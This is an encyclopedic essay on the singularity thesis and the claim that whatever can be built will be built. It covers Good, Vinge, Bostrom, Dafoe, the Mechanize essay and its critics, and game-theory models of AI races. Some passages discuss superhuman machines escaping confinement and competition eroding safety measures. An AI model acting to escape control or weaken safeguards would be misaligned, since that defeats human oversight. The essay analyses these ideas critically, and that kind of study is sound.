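# The technological singularity and the claim that whatever can be built will be built

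## What the singularity thesis says and what "inevitable" can mean

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which smarter-than-human intelligence drives technical progress so fast that earlier ways of forecasting human affairs fail. Most people who predict it expect this intelligence to come from computers, though some expect it to come from human minds enhanced by machines or biology. Many of them also claim that nobody can prevent the singularity, because people build whatever they see they can build and stand to gain from. The idea took shape between the 1950s and the 1990s in an obituary, a technical paper, a magazine column and a conference talk, and the people who developed it did not all mean the same thing by it.

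### The founding statements

In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend and fellow mathematician John von Neumann, who helped to found game theory and modern computing. They discussed the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam's one-sentence paraphrase gives no date or mechanism and does not mention thinking machines. It also leaves unclear which of them used the word "singularity". In the preceding sentence, Ulam reported von Neumann's worry that people might lose their curiosity about science and turn to quite different things, which suggests that von Neumann did not think progress was bound to continue.

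I. J. Good, a British statistician and wartime codebreaker, supplied a mechanism. Good (1962) argued that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with a baby's for many times the money, and one with a baby Newton's for a little more. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was constructed and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively.

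Good then wrote a longer paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; also dated 1965), which he opened by stating that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. Most readers know the paper's famous argument from a quotation in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Collections such as organism.earth's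 *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* leave out the proviso, so his claim reads as unconditional.

Good's argument has a gap. The premise that a machine can design a better machine implies that there will be a better machine. An explosion also requires that each improvement not make the next one so much harder that the gains shrink away. Good wrote "unquestionably" instead of arguing for this. He was more careful about timing and gave only odds, saying it was "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. His plea for early construction also makes sense only if construction might come late or never.

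Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, first used the full phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he wrote a short column about the idea for the magazine *Omni*, which his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* describes as his first attempt at the subject in print. According to the extract in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. A novelist who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, which implies that only a catastrophe would prevent the singularity. The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, regard the column as the first published statement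 that the singularity is inevitable. They add that Vinge was surer of the outcome than of the technical process leading to it, which he considered unimportant and thought nobody could yet predict.

Ten years later, at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge described four possible routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers may build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks may wake up, together with their users, as superhuman entities. The interfaces between people and computers may become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhuman. Or biologists may find ways to improve the natural human intellect. Vinge gave the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since the others stay open if one is blocked. But he also said that the first three all depend on better computer hardware, and in notes he added in 2003, printed in *Technological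 Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he allowed that the biological route depends on it too, indirectly. The routes are therefore not independent, and a stall in hardware would hold back all four.

The steady improvement of hardware was also the basis for Vinge's prediction that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. An acquaintance had teased him that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so he gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. In 2003 he still found the range reasonable.

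Vinge knew Ulam's sentence but did not think it anticipated his own idea. He read von Neumann's remark as describing ordinary progress that becomes too fast and too complex to follow. Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. A century of dizzying invention by human engineers would therefore bear out von Neumann's remark but leave Vinge's forecast unfulfilled.

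Later writers described the singularity in different ways. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a review for policy makers, found three elements in every careful account: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. But it is possible to accept some of these without the others. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden discusses, accepts acceleration and even superintelligence but sees no discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale the arrival of smarter minds need not be more important than earlier steps in complexity. Vinge himself allowed for a more gradual change. His notes of 2003 distinguish a "hard takeoff", in which superhuman control arrives within a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff" of decades or perhaps more than a century, which is hard to describe as a single point. The mathematical meaning of "singularity" does not resolve this difficulty, since Vinge (2005),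 in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, explained that he meant a place where some regularity is lost, and not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite.

### The "if" in Vinge's claim

Later debate focused on Vinge's conditional claim that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". Vinge was certain only that people would bring it about if nature and engineering allowed it. In 2005 he called the singularity "not at all a sure thing", though he considered it the most likely future if there was no catastrophe. More than once, he listed signs that would show it was not coming.

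In 1993 Vinge said the sign that the singularity was not coming would be hardware performance levelling off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work that further improvement required. By 2003 he thought he had missed the strongest objection, which was that engineers might get all the raw computing power they wanted and still fail to organise it into anything superhuman. He proposed a half-joking law that the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system grows in proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware. In symbols, E = k log H, where E is the software's greatest possible effectiveness, H is the hardware's power relative to today's and k is a constant. Each doubling of H then adds the same amount, k log 2, to E. Twenty doublings make the hardware about a million times as powerful but improve the software by only twenty equal steps, and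 twenty more steps would require hardware another million times as powerful. If this law held, exponential progress in hardware would produce only slow, steady progress in software, with no runaway improvement. Large software projects would fail, and demand for hardware would fall behind supply.

None of this affects the other half of the sentence. Vinge held that if the singularity is possible, people will bring it about even if every government in the world is in deadly fear of it, because each advance in automation gives its owner an edge over rivals.

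### Technological determinism

Vinge's confidence about people resembles an older view, technological determinism, which holds that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Someone can accept either of these claims without the other. One historian may believe that the steam engine remade nineteenth-century towns but that its inventors could easily have built something else, while another may think that the engine was bound to come but that the towns chose how to use it. Scholars mostly use the label "technological determinism" as a criticism and seldom apply it to themselves. Constructivists, who form the opposing school, point to the quarrels, fashions and interests that decide which design wins. Much of the dispute depends on the time scale being studied. Anyone who follows a single machine from month to month sees choices everywhere, while anyone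 who compares whole centuries sees mainly the designs that survived competition. Belief in an inevitable singularity requires only the claim that technology develops by its own logic.

### Three claims that often travel together

Someone who says that the singularity is inevitable may be asserting any of three things.

The **pursuit claim** is that once people see that a technology is reachable and useful, someone will try to build it. The **acceleration claim** is that technical progress speeds itself up because each advance helps to produce the next. Its best-known form is the "law of accelerating returns" of the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. The **prevention claim** is that laws, norms and agreements can delay a valuable technology but cannot stop it.

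Vinge's paper contains all three, and he moves between them quickly. He argues that governments could not prevent the singularity because the advantages of automation are so attractive. That is a reason to expect that someone will try, but it does not show that nobody can stop them.

The petrol leaf blower shows that the claims are independent. Someone saw that a small engine and a fan would clear a lawn, built one and found buyers, as the pursuit claim predicts. But a leaf blower doesn't help anyone design the next one, so its development doesn't accelerate. The prevention claim also fails, because the machine is so loud that a town council can enforce a ban by listening for it.

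Suppose instead that each generation of blowers had a better motor, which the factory then used in the tools that made the next generation. Progress would speed further progress for as long as the factory ran. But a useful, feasible silent model might still go unbuilt for decades because nobody tried to build it, and the council's ban would still work. In this case, only the acceleration claim holds.

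Or suppose that blowers were silent and that anybody could assemble one in a shed from the parts of a hair dryer. A ban would not stop anyone who wanted one. Yet the design might never improve, and fifty years might pass before anybody tried to make an obviously useful attachment. In that case, only the prevention claim would be true.

The example is trivial, but the lesson also applies to larger machines. Evidence that computing improves exponentially is not evidence that a treaty would fail, or vice versa.

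### Four strengths of "inevitable"

Each of these claims also comes in different strengths. Fisher and Severini separate "strong" believers in an AI-driven transformation, who hold that it must come, from "weak" ones, who hold that it probably will. They put Vinge and Kurzweil among the strong and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the weak, because Bostrom attached the conditions that present trends continue and that superintelligence proves technically feasible. Only the strong view claims inevitability, and people who claim it use the word in at least four senses.

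"Inevitable" can mean that a technology will arrive some day. Bostrom proposed a version of this claim, which the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* entry describes as the hypothesis that people will eventually obtain every capability that the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological efforts do not cease. This is very hard to refute. If a technology has not arrived after a thousand years, it may still arrive later. If research stops, the hypothesis no longer applies. Such a stop is plausible, and Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* lists extinction, recurrent collapse and a plateau among the possible futures, alongside a posthuman one. Only a permanent refusal to develop something, while other research went on, would refute the conjecture, and nobody will be able to observe that a refusal is permanent. Because the conjecture sets no date, it gives no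 guidance on whether to expect a technology in ten years or ten thousand.

A forecast with a date is worth making because it can fail. Good's forecast, which he called "more probable than not", expired at the end of the twentieth century. The American historian Henry Adams, as Fisher and Severini recount, extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and in 1909 predicted that technical progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest, but it did not. Vinge's range expires at the end of 2030. A believer who says after each failure that the event is merely late is again predicting only that it will happen "some day".

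"Inevitable" can mean that an invention will be made **soon after it becomes possible**. Vinge made a claim of this kind when he wrote that if people can create human equivalence in a machine, they can create something more intelligent "shortly thereafter". A long period in which the knowledge, the parts and the demand were all present but nobody built the invention would count against such a claim. If the only proof that an invention had become possible is that somebody made it, no such delay can be detected. A fair test has to date when the invention became possible by some other evidence, such as when the last necessary component went on sale.

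"Inevitable" can mean that technology has a built-in sequence and develops **in the same order everywhere**. Any society that advances far enough will pass through the same stages, though not necessarily at the same speed. Two societies without contact that took the same steps in different orders would be evidence against this claim, as would a society that advanced far while skipping a step that others thought indispensable. Societies in contact provide much less evidence because they copy each other.

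In the strongest sense, "inevitable" means that the technology will be built **whatever anyone chooses**. Vinge intended this sense when he imagined all the world's governments afraid and powerless. People are the initiators, he wrote, and can set the initial conditions so that things go better or worse, but they cannot choose whether the singularity happens. Evidence against inevitability in this sense would be a case of restraint, in which people decided not to develop or deploy a technology they thought feasible and valuable, and it then stayed unbuilt or unused.

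A defender can reply to any such case in two ways, and both can make the claim empty. The first is to say that the technology cannot have been valuable, or somebody would have built it. This is circular unless value is measured independently of whether anyone built it, for example by what experts at the time expected to gain. The second is to say that restraint only delayed the technology. That may be true, but the defender must then say how long a delay has to last before it counts as prevention. On the strictest reading, a ban that holds for eighty years and then lapses has prevented nothing, though people who spent their whole lives under it might disagree.

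### Which evidence bears on which claim

Growth curves and research statistics, such as the rate of improvement per unit of research effort, can help test the acceleration claim, but they don't show whether anyone could halt the process. Philosophers can find a missing premise, as in Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, but testing that premise requires measurement.

The evidence relevant to the pursuit claim is the record of who tried to build what, and what scientists said about why they went ahead. Game theory adds the conditions under which rivals would rationally try even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. The prevention claim depends on cases where somebody decided to slow or give up a civil technology, a weapon or a line of biological research, and on how AI developers and governments responded to proposals to slow down. These cases need care because histories of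 technology favour what people built, and machines that engineers considered and dropped leave few traces. Counting only the successes will make every invention look inevitable.

Multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently make the same discovery or invention, supports some senses of inevitability much better than others. If two chemists who read the same journals find the same compound within a year of each other, that is good evidence that discoveries come soon after they become possible. It is poor evidence that discoveries come in the same order everywhere, since the same history led up to both chemists' work, and it is no evidence about what would have happened if both had been told to stop.

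## The argument that whatever can be built will be built

People who think the singularity is unstoppable mostly argue from competition. Vinge stated the argument in three sentences in 1993. Others had already reached similar conclusions through different arguments, and later writers have tried to fix the weak points in his.

### Vinge's argument from competition

With the steps that Vinge left unstated filled in, his argument runs:

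1. Every advance in automation gives its owner an advantage over people who lack it, whether in trade, in war or even in art.
2. A series of such advances leads to superhuman intelligence, if superhuman intelligence is possible at all.
3. At every stage, several rivals are able to make the next advance.
4. No ban binds all of these rivals.
5. A rival whom no ban binds will take the advantage.
6. Therefore a ban decides only who makes the next advance first, and if superhuman intelligence is possible, somebody will reach it.

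The argument depends mostly on the claim that no ban binds every rival, and Vinge gave no argument for that claim. He wrote that even if every government feared the singularity, forbidding an advance "merely assures that someone else" will get it first. If every government forbids it, that someone else must be a government that breaks its word or a private group that works in secret. Either may exist, but how likely that is depends on how much the work costs and how easily inspectors can detect it. A machine that needs its own power station, for example, is harder to hide than one that fits on a desk.

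Vinge's paper gives a reason to think that such a ban would be hard even to draft. One of his four routes is closer links between people and computers, and he observed that most of the engineers who improve those links do not recognise their work as part of this route. To close it, a government would have to forbid things that nobody fears, including Vinge's examples of portable interfaces, software for group work and chess tournaments for teams of people and machines.

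The claim about advantage is doubtful for the last step in the series. Vinge thought that a superhuman machine would not be its makers' tool and that nobody could keep it confined. If so, the last step would give its owner no lasting advantage, and a rival who understood this would have no competitive reason to take it. Vinge also expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers, who might think they were only adjusting some parameters. Rivals could then reach the singularity by accident, through advances that each looked advantageous. But the argument then fits ignorant rivals better than the well-informed and frightened governments he described.

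He applied the same reasoning to safety. Any built-in rules strict enough to control a superhuman machine would make it less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous design. This is in tension with his concession that people can still set the initial conditions. He compared them to someone starting an avalanche, who may nudge it without knowing which nudge is right. If competition removes every safeguard that puts a machine at a disadvantage, the only initial conditions likely to last are those that have no effect on its competitiveness or improve it.

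Vinge also doubted that competition has to be so fierce. He suggested that people evolved to see it as deadly, but that losers today often copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. When losing does so little harm, a rival can choose not to pursue some advances.

### Older versions

Nearly forty years earlier, von Neumann (1955) had argued in *Can we survive technology?* that bans on particular technologies would fail. He wrote the essay for the business magazine *Fortune* while on leave to serve on the US Atomic Energy Commission. One of his computers had played a key role in building the hydrogen bomb, so he had first-hand experience of the kind of technology he thought nobody could ban.

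He called prohibition a "pseudosolution" for several reasons. The sciences and technologies depend on one another so closely that, in the long run, stopping any one of them would require stopping all technical progress. Useful and harmful techniques are so closely related that nobody can separate them, and officials who tried to keep military science apart from open science succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. A ban would have to last much longer, and it would have to be worldwide because anyone who broke it might gain a military advantage. But nations would have to settle their quarrels before an authority strong enough to enforce such a ban could exist.

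Von Neumann gave most weight to a cultural reason. Prohibiting invention went against "the whole ethos of the industrial age", and he thought people would accept a ban only after the disasters they feared had happened.

The point about enforcement fills part of the gap in Vinge's argument by showing that a worldwide and permanent ban needs something close to a world government. An imperfect or temporary ban might still achieve something, and von Neumann himself allowed that a gain of a few years can matter in military secrecy. His claim that nobody can separate harmful techniques from useful ones is more plausible for a general-purpose tool such as the computer than for a product that needs a rare material and a special factory.

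He expected people to learn to control the climate, and warned that once such powers exist, "they will be exploited". "For progress there is no cure", he wrote, but he thought a long run of small, correct decisions might bring relative safety. He thought it would be far better to end war as an instrument of national policy than to prohibit technologies, though he doubted that people would manage it. Ending war would remove much of the reason to race to develop dangerous technologies, which a ban would leave in place.

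Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and lay theologian, reached a similar conclusion without relying on war. He used "technique" to mean every method that people arrive at rationally and value for its efficiency, including machines, office routines and propaganda. In *The Technological Society*, first published in French in 1954, he argued that people use any technique as soon as it is available, whether it is good or evil. Once someone has calculated the most efficient means, anyone who prefers another looks irrational, so people have little real choice. He thought a French politician had expressed the attitude of the age in saying that because the atomic bomb was possible, it was necessary.

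Ellul's mechanism, unlike Vinge's, would work in a society with no rivals. But it requires people to rank efficiency above everything else, so every technique they reject as cruel, ugly or unholy counts against it. It also concerns the use of techniques that already exist, so it is less useful for predicting whether anyone will invent the next one.

Hasan Ozbekhan, a planner at the System Development Corporation in California, supplied the slogan in the subtitle of *The triumph of technology* (1967), "'can' implies 'ought'". It reverses the philosophers' maxim that nobody has a duty to do what is impossible, so that being feasible becomes reason enough to do something. Ozbekhan was diagnosing a habit of mind and did not consider it a law. He wanted planners to settle their norms first and then assess what is feasible in light of them, so that expediency no longer ruled policy. Ellul dismissed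 such hopes in *The Technological System*, where he mocked people who thought a change of awareness or values would be enough to bring technology under control, and compared their remedy to the touch of a magic wand.

### Completion and selection

Bostrom's completion conjecture is that people will eventually obtain every possible capability unless research stops. The conjecture does not depend on rivalry or a love of efficiency. He argues that a neglected technology becomes easier to develop while people work on other things. Instruments and understanding improve until a tiny effort is enough, or somebody finds an indirect route to the same capability. He compared research to pouring sand into a large box. Where people pour determines where the piles rise first, but the box will fill if they keep pouring.

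If the conjecture is right, a ban becomes harder to enforce every year. For example, if the cost of a forbidden project halves every two years, a project that costs a billion dollars today will cost about a million in twenty years, and far more people will be able to attempt it. But the same progress gives inspectors better instruments, and the conjecture offers no reason to think that concealment will improve faster than detection.

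Bostrom still recommended a policy of differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. One can therefore believe that whatever can be built will be built and still care a great deal about what is built first. Von Neumann would have been sceptical, since the policy depends on telling harmful technologies from useful ones.

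The political scientist Allan Dafoe offered a different way to repair the argument in a 2015 paper, *On Technological Determinism*. He called his mechanism "military–economic adaptationism". Societies compete in war and trade, and those that adopt powerful technologies, along with the institutions needed to use them, tend to conquer, outgrow or impress the others, which then disappear or imitate them. Over long periods, competition leaves only a narrow range of paths open. This can happen without anyone wanting it. Even if most societies refused a technology on principle, the few that accepted it might still replace them.

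This is a better argument than Vinge's because it explains where the pressure comes from and when to expect it. It also implies that the pressure is weak where competition is weak. How long selection takes depends on the size of the advantage. If a society that adopts a technology grows by 3 per cent a year and one that refuses it grows by 2 per cent, the adopter needs about 71 years to double its size relative to the refuser. If the adopter grows by 30 per cent a year, it needs less than three. Someone who thinks that competition will force every nation to adopt advanced AI within a decade is relying on something like the 30 per cent figure, which is a forecast about AI and has little to do with Dafoe's history.

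Selection is also limited because it favors whatever helped societies survive earlier contests. A technology that ruined every society at once would leave no survivors to learn from it, so selection does not ensure that societies can survive the path competition drives them along.

### The claim that the future is already written

The fullest recent defence of inevitability is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), which argues that machines that entirely replace human workers will come whatever anyone does. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil have a commercial stake in this claim, though that does not make it wrong. They run Mechanize, a company that sells the means to automate work, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

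They compared humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They argued that societies will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, regardless of what anyone now chooses. This thesis is unusually strong because it combines a fixed sequence with an outcome that nobody can prevent.

Their central idea is that people discover the "tech tree" rather than design it. Inventions depend on earlier inventions, as the telescope depends on ground lenses, and nature determines these dependencies. For evidence, they pointed to inventors who arrived at the same device independently and to societies that converged without contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met a people who had developed apart from Europe for more than 10,000 years but still had irrigated fields, cities on a grid, a concept of zero, currency and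 tax collectors. As a modern example, Barnett and colleagues inferred from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model at the level of GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4, a language model, in 2022 and released it in 2023.

Dependencies only partly determine the order of inventions, though. Lenses must come before telescopes, but a lens-grinder can make a microscope before a telescope. Two separate branches of such a tree, with five inventions each, can interleave in 252 orders without breaking any dependency.

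Barnett and colleagues proposed a rule to explain why people have refused some technologies. People can hold back a technology, they argued, if a substitute does the job about as well for nearly the same price, as with nuclear power, or if the benefits will take so long to arrive that nobody loses much by waiting. They gave human cloning as an example of the second case, since it might take many decades to give a country any edge. When a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, as nuclear weapons did, they expected every attempt to prevent its development to fail.

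They then applied the rule to AI. A machine can in principle do any task, so advanced AI would raise output almost everywhere, and a nation that declined it would soon fall behind. They also argued that AI cannot serve as the substitute if it only assists people. A person with a vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room to clean it, while a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

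Proponents of the rule overestimate how well their other historical cases support it. Catholic monarchs tried to license and censor the printing press, Britain tried to stop the export of industrial machinery, and the United States tried in the 1990s to restrict strong encryption. In each case, governments were trying to control the spread of something that already existed and that others could copy from a book, a drawing or a disk. Their failures are good evidence that copying is hard to stop, but much weaker evidence about whether people could decline to build something that nobody has yet built and that would have to be built at great expense and in plain view.

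### Replies to the essay

The most detailed reply came three weeks later from Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs. Drago wants to build AI that works for individual users and keeps them in the economy, so he too has a product that depends on the answer. *Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025) names the position it attacks after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will go to hell. Drago argues that the belief that technology is predestined excuses the people who build it.

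Drago discussed the same Mexican example in relation to convergence. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals. Drago answered that people can push carts and wheelbarrows, and that the Incas loaded their llamas but never harnessed them. He added that Greeks of the second century BC built a geared machine for tracking the heavens, and that nobody made anything of similar complexity until at least the fourteenth century.

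A defender may well be right that local conditions explain the difference, since wheels were less useful on steep ground without oxen. But a complex state that ran its transport without wheels is still evidence against a single order of development. The Greek machine is evidence against the idea that inventions follow promptly once they become possible. Neither case shows that a society can do without a useful technology for ever, since carts and gears did arrive.

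Drago's best argument concerns substitutes. For a long time coal and oil had no good rival. People worried about the climate spent public money on wind and solar power while these were still uneconomic, and kept spending until the price came down. Barnett and colleagues treat the availability of a substitute as a fact about the world, but in this case people brought it about deliberately. If they can do that once, the rule no longer marks a fixed boundary between technologies people can refuse and those they cannot.

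The best defence of the rule is that solar power spread when it became cheap, and that AI which assists workers may never match AI which replaces them. Drago argued that assistive systems are more useful today and that having many individual customers would help their makers improve quickly, but he admitted that he could not guarantee success. He also thought the chance might pass, because once enough people have lost their earnings, they can no longer pay for the tools that would keep them employed.

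He also complained, fairly, that the essay's defenders can dismiss any technology people left unbuilt as unimportant. Barnett and colleagues could avoid this circular reasoning by naming in advance some technologies that have no substitute and would bring benefits within, say, ten years, then waiting to see whether anyone manages to refuse one.

Drago's charge of inconsistency is weaker. He wrote that people who believed their cause was inevitable would not need to do anything for it, yet Mechanize is recruiting. But an event can be certain while its date depends on how hard people work, and Barnett and colleagues said openly that their remaining choice was whether to hasten it.

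A second reply builds on that admission. *Water Above the Ocean* accepts a kind of technological determinism and agrees that the way people produce things does much to shape their societies. It objects to the picture of the stream, because water also sits in lakes and clouds, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. The route also matters. The blogger thinks Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia left it slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. A faster transition to AI gives a society less time to prepare, and those who speed it up are responsible for the lost time even if the transition would have come anyway.

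This seems right, and it affects both sides. If somebody else would have built the technology later, a company that builds it now is responsible for the good or harm that comes from having it sooner. The blogger acknowledged that delay has victims too, such as the people whom self-driving cars would have saved. Barnett and colleagues therefore need to show that sooner is better, but they spent only a short passage on it, promising longer lives, new cures and material abundance. Drago countered with an article that Barnett had written earlier in 2025, which gave about a one-in-three chance that human wages would crash below subsistence within twenty years. Mechanize has replied to such worries by saying that taxation and public spending would share out the wealth. The dispute is about whether to hurry, and it can't be settled by arguing that the technology will be built eventually.

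### From "someone will" to "nobody can stop it"

Even if somebody will build whatever can be built, it does not follow that everyone must. *Water Above the Ocean* gives the example of the Amish, who still exist despite the pressures of modern life. The obvious reply is that they are protected by a state with a modern army, and that a country which followed their example would have to find its own protector. Whether everyone must build therefore depends on how stronger societies treat those that are slower to adopt technology, and the blogger conceded that in a feudal age the stronger would have conquered the slower.

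Rivalry makes it more likely that someone will build a technology, but does not guarantee it. Suppose that n parties are able to build it, and that each independently has a probability p of going ahead. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in ten, the chance is 19 per cent with two parties, 65 per cent with ten and 96 per cent with thirty. The sound core of Vinge's argument is that, with enough independent rivals, someone will probably go ahead even if nearly all are reluctant.

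This calculation, however, assumes that the parties decide independently. If all thirty follow the same treaty or the same scientists, or buy an essential part from the same supplier, their decisions are correlated. In the extreme case where they all decide alike, the chance stays at one in ten however many there are. Real rivals fall somewhere between independence and complete agreement, and only those that can afford the attempt count. Bostrom's conjecture gives a reason to expect their number to grow.

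Hindsight makes the argument look stronger than it is. When Barnett and colleagues measured how long GPT-4 took to arrive after it became possible, they already knew that the model existed and could identify computing power as the last missing ingredient. Choosing a different ingredient would give a different wait. Drago mentioned several decisions that were not driven by profit, including Google's publication of the research paper behind modern language models and the donations that funded OpenAI's start as a non-profit. If those decisions had gone the other way, the same computing power might have stayed unused for longer, and nobody would now cite 2020 as the year GPT-4 became possible.

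The philosopher David Chalmers made a more careful argument than Vinge. In a 2010 paper, he argued that human-level machines would lead to superhuman ones unless "defeaters" prevented people or machines from using their abilities. Some defeaters are situational, such as a war or a natural disaster. Others are motivational, since those who could build the next machine may not want to, or others may actively stop them. Chalmers expected the main obstacles to a singularity to be motivational rather than limits on capacity.

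Vinge, then, thought possibility was enough, while Chalmers thought that people must also want to build the thing and not be stopped. Such a condition could make the claim trivial, since anything will happen unless something prevents it. Chalmers avoided this by specifying which kinds of obstacle he meant, so that one can look for them. A defender of Vinge would reply that disinclination prevents something from being built only if it is nearly universal, because one willing group is enough. This reply relies on the formula above, so its strength depends on the number and independence of the groups. It applies less to active prevention, which requires only that the unwilling be strong enough to stop the few who are willing.

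### Technology as an agent

Much writing on inevitability makes technology the subject of the sentence, saying that it advances, demands or will not wait. The American historian Leo Marx thought this habit hazardous. In a passage that *Shells and peripherals* reprints, he wrote that "technology, as such, makes nothing happen", but that people have come to credit it with an almost magical power over history. The belief relieves citizens of difficult decisions and makes them feel more powerless.

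The political theorist Langdon Winner made a similar complaint in his 1998 MIT Technology Review column, *Prophets of Inevitability*. He had been reading books for the new millennium that described technical change as a "tectonic force" or as obeying a dozen laws. He replied that close study of how technologies develop reveals engineers, corporate planners and other interested parties making choices. Household refrigerators run on electric motors rather than gas because the electric power industry influenced consumers' purchases decades ago. He also noted that the prophets gain rewards such as lecture fees and book contracts.

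Winner's refrigerator example illustrates what this kind of history can establish. It shows that people might have kept their food cold by another method, but not that they might have gone without cold food. The completion conjecture concerns capabilities, so someone who believes it can accept Winner's whole account. Barnett and colleagues cannot accept it so easily, because they also claimed that societies develop technologies in roughly the same way.

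Tudge and Schmitt (2026) write in *Acting Upon Us* that researchers who study science and technology as social activities have "conclusively rejected" technological determinism. But they define it as the idea that technology alone shapes society, and neither Vinge's argument nor Dafoe's requires that. Both describe people and states acting under pressure from other people and states. In any sentence where technology "demands" something, one can substitute a general or an investor without weakening the competitive argument.

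The translation is still useful because it replaces a force with people whose reasons one can examine and perhaps change. Winner also warned that if everyone believes a trend is inescapable, it probably will become so. A defender of the argument may answer that real competitive pressure does not go away when people stop believing in it, and that a firm that has already lost its customers to a rival gains nothing by calling the loss a choice. But where nobody has yet built the technology, much of the pressure consists of each party's expectation that the others will build it, and confident talk of inevitability can strengthen that expectation.

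## How rivalry, and belief in rivalry, can force development

What a party would gain by building alone affects how much its expectations about its rivals should influence its decision. In a simple game that illustrates this, two countries each choose whether to build a dangerous technology or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. The game is symmetric, so the table gives only one country's payoffs.

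| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Build | 4 or 2 | 1 |

Suppose a country gets 4 if it builds while its rival holds back, 3 if both hold back, 1 if both build, and 0 if it holds back while its rival builds. Building is better by 1 whatever the rival does, so neither country's choice depends on what it believes about the other. Both build and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual promise to hold back does not help unless somebody enforces it, because each side gains by breaking it.

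Now suppose that building alone is worth only 2, because the technology is dangerous to its owner. A country that expects its rival to build should still build, but one that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, though each can catch a hare alone. Let p be the probability that one country assigns to the other holding back. Holding back is then worth 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p on average, and building is worth 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p. Holding back is at least as good when 3p ≥ 1 + p, or when p is at least one half.

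The 50 per cent threshold depends on the payoffs. If x is the payoff from building alone, a country should hold back only when p, the probability that its rival will also hold back, is at least 1/(4 − x). That threshold is 33 per cent at x = 1 and 67 per cent at x = 2.5. Above x = 3, no amount of confidence in the rival is enough. Vinge's claim that even frightened governments would go ahead amounts to saying that x is above 3.

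Many people who fear advanced AI think that a disaster would strike everyone, whoever built the machine. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this makes no difference to the race, because the harm appears in every player's payoffs and cancels out, so the fear of coming second still drives their decisions. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the harm cancels out only if the rival builds, since a country then suffers it whatever it does. If both countries lose 2 whenever either builds, then against a rival that builds, building gives −1 and holding back gives −2. Against a rival that holds back, building gives 2 and holding back gives 3. Building is therefore better only if the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to build, so a shared danger is a good reason not to start a race, but no reason to drop out of one that is certain to happen anyway.

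Researchers disagree about which game-theory model describes the United States and China. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the usual case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that matches people across most intellectual tasks) as a prisoner's dilemma, and reject that case. They argue that its supporters may overrate the prize and forget that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a two-player model in which self-interest can lead countries to a moratorium. The winner of a safe race gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is small, losing a safe race is nearly as good as winning it, so countries have little reason to accept extra danger to go faster.

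### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how carefully teams choose to build when they are racing to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

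A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a successful rival is worth s × e, where s is the safety level. But with n teams, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that figure exceeds 1, the team chooses full safety.

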